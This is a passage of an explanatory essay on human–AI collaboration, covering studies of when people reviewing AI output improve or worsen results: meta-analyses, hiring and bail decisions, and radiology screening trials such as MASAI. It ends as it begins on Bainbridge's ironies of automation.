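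A model that does a job well may still be bad at helping someone else do it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had models either complete seven work tasks themselves or write advice for a weaker model that would complete them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the task was not the best at helping with it. On three, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the other models. Both the worker and the judges were AI models, so people might respond differently. Still, a firm that chooses an AI assistant for its staff by how well it works alone may be using the wrong test.

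### Tool or teammate

The Procter & Gamble experiment also added to a dispute about what to call these systems. Fortune (2025) reported that it had shown AI to be a "genuine teammate" and more than a tool. The researchers make a similar case a little more carefully. GPT-4 matched the effect of a second person on quality, provided knowledge from another department, and improved people's mood, which are three of the usual reasons for having a team.

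They estimate that about 40 percent of the individuals' gain came from general assistance and the other 60 percent from AI replacing a colleague, because AI raised individuals' scores by 0.37 standard deviations but pairs' scores by only 0.15. They call this estimate indicative. The larger gain for individuals may not mean that AI acted as a teammate, since a good handbook on the other department's work would also help an employee working alone more than a pair that already included someone from that department.

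The experiment also didn't test whether it helps to think of AI as a teammate. It compared people who had GPT-4 with people who didn't, rather than telling one group that the software was a colleague and another that the same software was a tool.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues in his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) for treating AI as a tool rather than a teammate. He thinks designers who try to build teammates end up imitating people instead of building on what computers do better, such as searching enormous databases. He also argues that computers can't be legally or morally responsible for anything, so their design should keep people in control and make clear that people are responsible.

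Supporters of the word "teammate" can reply that GPT-4 differs from most tools, because it makes suggestions nobody asked for, answers objections, and can't be trusted the way a calculator can. *The Cybernetic Teammate* argues that people need some idea of how an AI system approaches problems, as they do with a colleague. This is true, but a human colleague may be the wrong model, because a person who writes good sonnets can be expected to count to 50, and GPT-4 may fail to.

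Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to the word "collaboration" on different grounds in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that it implies parties of similar standing who can choose goals and answer for what they do. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it reaches a goal, but people always choose the goal, and those people may not be the ones who work with the machine. An employee's AI "co-worker" usually belongs to the employer. If the agency translator thinks of the translation program as his colleague, he may forget that it serves the agency, even when the agency's interest in speed conflicts with his interest in getting the dose right.

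The uncertainty applies to credit as well as blame. Some of the BCG centaurs had ethical concerns about taking credit for work AI had produced, though few people have such concerns about work they do with a spreadsheet.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, tries to keep the idea of a team while staying clear about who is responsible. Writing mainly about war and medicine, he compares an AI system to a working dog and its user to the dog's handler. The two can work as a team, and the handler must learn what the dog can do and when it is likely to go wrong. But if the dog bites someone, people hold the handler responsible. Wood thinks people should, in time, come to see AI systems as real collaborators.

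This is a good answer to the claim that a teammate must share the blame, but it depends on the handler having real control. A dog handler trains with the dog and can hold it back. The agency translator doesn't have that control over his program, so calling him its handler would make it clear whom to blame without giving him any way to prevent the harm.

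## What 106 experiments say about adding a person to an AI

Some studies also test the AI alone, which the Procter & Gamble experiment did not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people and an AI each did a task alone and how well they did it together. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified.

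Those 74 papers reported 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes (measurements of how much difference the combination made). To compare them, the researchers converted each to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

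On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The experiments therefore found augmentation but no synergy on average. If only the measured score mattered, it would have been better to leave the work to the stronger party.

The gain over people alone may be overestimated, because there were signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. There were no such signs for the loss against the better of the person or the AI working alone, but that comparison is slightly unfair to the pair. It uses whichever did better in the results, where luck may have helped one side, while an employer has to choose beforehand.

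### Which pairs did better

Results varied widely between experiments, and the type of task explained some of the variation. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples. On decision tasks, the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.27).

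On tasks that involved creating something, such as a summary or an image, the pair did better (g = 0.19). This is weak evidence of synergy, because there are only 34 effect sizes and the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. But the difference between decision tasks and creation tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts that the machine can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, so when they disagreed, one of the two decisions had to be rejected.

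Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. When people were better, the pair outperformed either one alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One group of researchers got both results with the same experimental design. Participants saw an item and the AI's prediction, and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on that kind of item.

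| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at telling when the AI is wrong. The experiment didn't test this directly, but some arithmetic shows why it would matter so much.

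### When a reviewer helps

Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A reviewer changes some of its right answers to wrong ones, at rate o, and some of its wrong answers to right ones, at rate c. The accuracy of the pair is then:

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

The first part is the right answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second is the wrong answers that the reviewer repairs. The reviewer helps only if the total is greater than a, which means that (1 − a)c must be greater than ao. Rearranging gives:

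c/o > a/(1 − a)

The left side measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong answers from correct ones. The right side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one, which rises steeply as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | c/o must exceed | Share of right answers a reviewer can spoil before doing harm, if they repair half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 18% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 9% |
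| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

A reviewer can therefore go from improving results to worsening them, with no loss of skill, because the employer installed a better model.

In the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 percent, and more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones. In the hotel task, they must have changed at least 5 percent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

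Someone who ignores the machine and always uses their own judgment has the same effect as replacing it. If there are two options and the person is right with probability h, then c is h and o is 1 − h, so the person helps only if h is greater than a. Reviewers who are less accurate than the machine can still help, but only by choosing carefully when to overrule it.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs, so c/o was at most 4.4. Reviewers like these could improve an AI that is right less than about 81 percent of the time, but would make a more accurate one worse. The 81 percent figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone who caught an error also knew the right answer.

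### When some errors cost more

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose that missing an error costs k times as much as overriding a right answer. Without a reviewer, the average cost per case is k(1 − a). With one, it is k(1 − a)(1 − c) + ao. The reviewer now helps if:

c/o > a/(k(1 − a))

If a missed error does k times as much harm as a needless override, the new threshold is the old one divided by k. For an AI that is 99 percent accurate, the threshold falls from 99 to about 2 when k is 50. With an AI that accurate, the experts who checked the teaching videos would be worth having if k were at least 23.

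When the stakes are high, a reviewer can therefore be worth having even if they make the pair less accurate. For example, a pharmacist who holds back a prescription that the software passed may make an unnecessary phone call, while a missed overdose could kill someone. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly think it may be worth keeping people in radiology and bail decisions if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

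This argument works only when wrongly overriding the software does less harm than wrongly accepting its output. A pharmacist who dismisses a correct warning can cause an overdose, so high stakes are then a reason to make overriding harder. It might make sense to let one pharmacist stop any prescription but require two to release a prescription that the software has stopped. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's pay and the delay that review causes.

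No value of k can rescue a reviewer who approves everything, since c and o are then both zero and the person changes nothing.

### Recruiters with a better AI

People may check less when the machine is good. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which decisions were right.

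Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, or with one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and only the other 32 counted towards the results. The figures below are approximate and adjust for differences in the recruiters' backgrounds.

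| Accuracy of the AI | Time per application | Followed the AI | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| 100% | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent over 50 percent longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI. This is fairly good evidence that a better AI reduced effort, but the evidence that it made decisions worse is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker AI scored higher on a ten-point scale that also accounted for confidence, but that result was borderline statistically significant.

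Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a simple model. The effort of looking closely at an application is worthwhile only if the machine might well be wrong. A better machine leaves fewer doubtful cases, so a rational recruiter checks fewer applications and misses some of the remaining errors. Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, but the real recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time when they worked alone.

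The recruiters put in too little effort, and they also overrode the AI when they shouldn't have. In the 85 percent group, the figures imply that they overrode about half of the AI's wrong recommendations and over a fifth of its right ones. Their c/o was therefore about 2.4, below the 5.7 they needed. People with the perfect AI knew that it was almost never wrong, yet they wrongly rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations.

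### Judges who override risk scores

The recruiters had little at stake beyond a bonus of up to $20. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a decision with much higher stakes, whether to release someone before trial. They analysed 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

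These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by relying on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases indicate how often that whole group would miss court or get arrested again. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look worse just for being lenient.

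On average, the judges' overrides raised this misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding it at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

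Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would require identifying them, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to do that reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases each. Most employers would have even more trouble identifying their best reviewers.

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, perhaps because judges who follow the algorithm get less blame if something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so making these judges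 more answerable to the public changed their decisions without making them noticeably more accurate.

### The case for removing the reviewer

In the recruiter experiment, the better AI was right 85 percent of the time, but recruiters using it were right only about 74 percent of the time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, therefore thinks firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them attentive. He also doubts that the small difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate, partly because Dell'Acqua gave them different descriptions as well as different percentages.

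Collins is right about accuracy in this experiment, and the bail study supports him for the average judge. His argument also gets stronger as AI improves, because a reviewer has to be better to be useful.

It does require somebody to know how accurate the AI is. Dell'Acqua had test scores for every applicant, but an ordinary employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. The AI could also become less accurate when the mix of applicants changes, and a firm without reviewers would need another way to notice, such as having experts examine a random sample of cases.

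There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved. Defendants, for example, may reasonably want a human judge to hear them even if an algorithm predicts better. But if reviewers make an organisation's decisions less accurate and don't prevent the worst errors, the organisation can't defend keeping the reviewers as a safeguard, though it may still find them useful as people to blame.

A less drastic option is to let the AI handle some cases alone and have people handle the rest. The 2024 meta-analysis has little evidence on this, because people made the final decision in over 95 percent of the set-ups. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to show a gain.

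Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, divided questions between an AI and people according to the AI's confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model, kept the answers it was confident about, and people recruited online could take over the others. Together they got 69.3 percent right, against 68.9 percent for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect division would have reached about 78 percent. The AI was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, which made those questions hard to find. Experts might have added more than these participants, whose majority answers were right about half the time.

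On the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7. Most of the gain came from people adopting right answers the AI suggested, and they did not improve significantly on questions it got wrong.

### Newer models and longer practice

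Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older programs that classify or predict, rather than chatbots like GPT-4. There was some reason to expect the loss to disappear with newer systems. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same loss appears in their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

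Only 54 experiments in the update tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the loss to −0.20. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested are probably well behind the ones people use now. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

Another objection is that the participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, without practice, and only ten studies told participants whether they had been right.

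Pairs tended to do better in those ten studies, especially when the AI explained its answers. g was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, though the interval included zero, and −0.31 with explanations alone. People may need to find out when the AI was wrong before its explanations can help them. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so feedback may not be the cause of the difference.

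If Berger and colleagues are right, the experiments underestimate what people could learn to do with AI, but not necessarily what they do with it at work, where many reviewers get no feedback either.

Two experiments from 2026 show that people and AI can do better together than either does alone. In one, *AI, Take the Wheel*, people answered questions with the help of AI systems. The people got slightly over a third right alone, and the best AI on each team got about three-quarters, but together they got 81.7 percent. Though much weaker than the AI, the people could compare two AI answers, as Cramton and Stephen did with their chess engines. They gave an answer that differed from both only 7.7 percent of the time.

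The other experiment made checking easier. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Los Angeles court on debt cases in which the defendant never responds. The court can then rule for the company claiming the debt, but only if the company's paperwork meets certain legal requirements. In 188 cases with such rulings, the researchers found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10 percent should have led to a smaller award.

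Their AI assistant checks each requirement and highlights the passage or table that supports its recommendation in the case file, which averages about 55 pages. In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6 percent more accurate on the average requirement and took 26 percent less time. They also generally did better than the assistant alone.

The students had more time than the court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case and have over a dozen requirements to check. The assistant might help the attorneys even more, because searching the file takes so long, or the attorneys might stop opening the highlighted passages.

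## Radiologists reading scans with AI

Cory Doctorow explains the difference between centaurs and reverse centaurs by describing two ways of selling the same software to a hospital. In his example, from the Democracy Now! interview *How to Think About AI* about his 2026 book, the hospital has ten radiologists, the doctors who diagnose patients from X-rays and other scans. Together they cost $3 million a year, and each reads about 100 X-rays a day.

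The hospital could keep all ten radiologists and pay another $1 million a year for an AI that flags a scan for a second look a couple of times a day. This costs a third more and should catch some tumours that the radiologists missed. Or the hospital could dismiss nine of them, share the $2.7 million a year in savings with the AI company, and have the tenth approve the AI's reports. When the AI misses something and a patient dies, the tenth radiologist takes the blame as what Doctorow calls an accountability sink.

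The tenth radiologist would have to approve 1,000 X-rays a day, or one every 29 seconds of an eight-hour shift. Radiologists in the experiment described below took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, and at that rate 1,000 patients would take over 46 hours. Doctorow exaggerates when he imagines the radiologist clicking "OK" a hundred times a minute, but nobody could properly check 1,000 scans a day.

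Doctorow says AI companies are selling the second arrangement, which was also the theme of his December 2025 lecture. The University of Washington's announcement of the lecture, *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), sums up his argument: AI can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss to fire you and use the AI anyway. He doesn't predict that this will happen to radiologists, because they are in short supply and some have told him they can dictate how they use AI.

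In his example, a second opinion from an AI makes radiologists more accurate, and a hospital can save money on radiologists only by checking scans less carefully. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and neither holds in general.

### A second opinion on chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist assessed some patients from the X-ray alone, some with an AI's predictions as well, some with the patient's clinical history (such as the doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), and some with both. Sixty-eight of the radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI.

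The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability that the patient had each of several conditions. The radiologists knew how well it had done in earlier tests and had seen 50 examples of its predictions. They gave their own probabilities and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in the middle of the chest, including the heart.

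The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A perfect combination of its predictions and a typical radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them. But the radiologists who saw the predictions were no more accurate on average than those who didn't. The predictions did influence them, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent. They also took about 4 percent longer. Having the clinical history, which the AI wasn't given, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

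The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before seeing it)

Odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they don't. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. Someone who reasons perfectly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already knew.

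The researchers estimated that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own opinion. The paper calls this "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias. Automation neglect by itself would only have made the AI less helpful, because a small adjustment in the right direction is still better than none.

The harm came instead from radiologists mistakenly treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises the estimate for one patient to 30 percent. The AI also reports 30 percent because of the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30 percent. Counting the AI's prediction as independent evidence, at full weight, would raise the estimate to 62 percent.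 With the weights from the experiment, it would still rise to about 40 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the cases. The AI would decide those it is confident about, and radiologists would read most of the others without seeing its prediction. How many cases each should get depends on the cost of missing a condition. The researchers calculated this for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all the cases. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half, mostly without the AI. Compared with having a radiologist read every scan, the most accurate division made fewer costly mistakes and saved $4.90 worth of time per patient.

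This was calculated from the experiment's data, and the study did not test it in a hospital. Radiologists might read differently if they knew they were only getting cases that were hard for the AI. Training might also help them use the AI better. If they combined the evidence perfectly, most of the cases that needed a person would go to a radiologist using the AI. About 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted which ones.

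The experiment also differs from Doctorow's version of a second opinion because the radiologists got a prediction for every patient, while his AI interrupts only a couple of times a day. An AI that interrupts only when its reading differs strongly from theirs would give them fewer chances to count the same shadow twice.

### When the suggestion is wrong

The tenth radiologist in Doctorow's example has to notice when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that measured how well radiologists can do this. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising what a scan shows. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them.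 Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled scans right. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that this group had over 15 years of experience on average. The AI was right on 70 percent of the last 40 scans. By the override formula in the previous section, the very experienced group would have slightly raised that accuracy, and the other two groups would have lowered it.

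These numbers probably exaggerate the problem in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so its mistakes weren't those of a working product. Every scan came with a suggestion, so the experiment also doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right without one. And five people are a very small group for judging the effect of experience.

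Later studies mostly find that experience helps readers resist AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. On scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing abnormal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers saw nothing abnormal in 19 of 30 readings either way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a similar difference among doctors training in radiology. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of those who had completed a breast-imaging rotation held steady.

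This is compatible with the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists trusted the AI too little, because people can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it in some of the cases where it is wrong. The form of the advice may matter too, since a finished rating is easier to copy than a probability.

Thomas Dratsch suggested several safeguards to RSNA, a society of radiologists. One was to show how confident the AI is. The chest X-ray experiment did that, and radiologists still did worse when the AI was uncertain. Another was to make sure that people feel accountable for their own decisions. This is a reasonable argument for putting a radiologist's name on the report, provided the radiologist has time to examine the scan carefully, because someone with 29 seconds per scan can miss a tumour however accountable they feel.

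### Sweden replaces some second readings

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested an arrangement that Doctorow's example doesn't include. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. About 90 percent of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 scans, and this arrangement takes about 110, or 45 percent fewer. The trial measured a reduction of 44 percent.

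The cancers that screening misses take longer to count. Researchers followed the women for two years to find interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and either before the next screening is due or within two years of the last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row of the table come from an earlier report on the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

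| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers without causing more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reported "fewer missed cancer cases", since there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did so.

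It is also harder to say how much the extra cancers matter. With AI, screening found roughly 75 more cancers than it would have at the old rate, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found more than two years later, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer years early may save a life, but some cancers grow so slowly that treating them does more harm than good. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the optimistic view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That view seems more likely to be right, though only longer follow-up could confirm it.

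MASAI shows that a hospital can substantially cut how much reading radiologists do without making screening worse. Doctorow's example omits this possibility, because his hospital either keeps all its radiologists and pays more or keeps one who can't check anything. But the Swedish programme started with two readers per scan, so it could remove one and still have a radiologist look at every mammogram. A hospital that dismissed nine of its ten radiologists would have to leave most scans without a proper human reading, which MASAI didn't test.

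Doctorow would probably also point out that Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, is a consultant in breast imaging. He told Democracy Now! that he would defer to radiologists on how to use AI to look for tumours. The people who designed the trial's division of work knew the job and had reason to care about missed cancers. But their design made one radiologist, instead of two, accountable for most scans. Researchers have used mock juries to study how people judge a radiologist who misses something an AI caught.

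The trial can't show which part of the arrangement helped. The AI both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, and no group's scans were read by one radiologist without AI or by the AI alone. A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, separated some of these effects by comparing several ways of reading the same mammograms. One radiologist with the AI found about 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did. The AI alone found about 2 percent fewer than the two radiologists, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse.

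The AI worked "alone" only in the first reading of the scans, where it replaced the human readers. A conference of radiologists still discussed any scan the AI scored highly.

ScreenTrustCAD also tested something close to Doctorow's more expensive arrangement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a scan to the conference even if neither of them had flagged it. This worked better than double reading without AI. A hospital that paid for this arrangement would get better screening, as Doctorow expects, but it could also get slightly better screening than it has now with AI and one fewer radiologist per scan. It would have to decide whether the difference between the two options was worth paying for a second radiologist.

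In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, a study called AI-STREAM compared reading with and without AI support. With AI, the detection rate was 13.8 percent higher, and the number of women called back for more tests didn't change significantly. This is better evidence for AI as a second opinion than the chest X-ray experiment provided, though the two studies used different software and different types of scan. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* similarly cautions that the benefits depend on the tool and on how a clinic fits it into its work.

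Hospitals have started to use these systems outside trials. Lund University reported that many Swedish regions had begun to adopt AI-supported screening. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while the reading workload fell by a third. Both results are consistent with MASAI's, but neither study randomly assigned women to AI, so other differences may explain part of the gains.

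### Jobs and skills

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists has since grown, and *Knowable Magazine* reports that it should rise by at least another 26 percent over the next three decades. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that the average income of American radiologists was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, although inflation accounts for most of that increase.

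The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is puzzled that AI has helped radiologists rather than replaced them. In a June 2025 comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he wrote that he knew of no task at which human radiologists beat AI. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and Narayanan suspects that this view leaves something out.

Part of the answer may be that he expected too much of AI. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did better than the AI on cases where it was uncertain, and they could use the patient's history. Regulators have mostly approved AI tools to support doctors rather than to work without them. Demand for scans is also growing. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece in the trade press, predicts that the American shortage of radiologists will last for decades, partly because the population is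 ageing.

During a shortage, a hospital can use the time AI saves to clear a backlog without dismissing anyone. The shortage also gives radiologists the bargaining power that Doctorow mentions. The employment figures are therefore good evidence that hospitals have not adopted his second arrangement, but they don't show what hospitals would do if radiologists were easy to replace.

Doctorow also worries about the skills of those who stay. In *Cory Doctorow*, he told Lacy that people who merely oversee an AI gradually lose the ability to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out these growths. Doctors there used it for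 only some patients, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

The drop is large for such a short time, and AI may not be the whole explanation. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed, and the patients may have differed. If AI was the cause, the result is more worrying than Doctorow's warning, because these doctors were working much like centaurs. They held the camera, decided where to look and used the AI as an aid, rather than approving a machine's reports, and they still seem to have become worse at working without it.

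Nobody has shown the same loss among the radiologists in MASAI. But the experiments on wrong suggestions give a reason to worry about trainees, because the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead. If AI takes over routine scans, trainees will get less of the practice that seems to protect their seniors.

Skill at checking an AI matters less if the AI is much better than the people checking it. In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* on a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

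These scores compare the AI alone with physicians working without it, so they don't show how physicians would do with its help. The colonoscopy study measured doctors without AI, but not the AI by itself. On the hard cases, a physician could improve on Microsoft's system by correcting some of the 17 percent it gets wrong, but only if they left nearly all of its right answers unchanged.

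## Operators who must take over: Air France 447 and the Uber test car

A radiologist who works with AI still has a scan to read every few minutes. Pilots on long flights and operators of self-driving test cars often have much less to do. They watch a machine that nearly always works, and when it fails they have to take control, sometimes within seconds.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do this job badly. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the system and taking over in an emergency.

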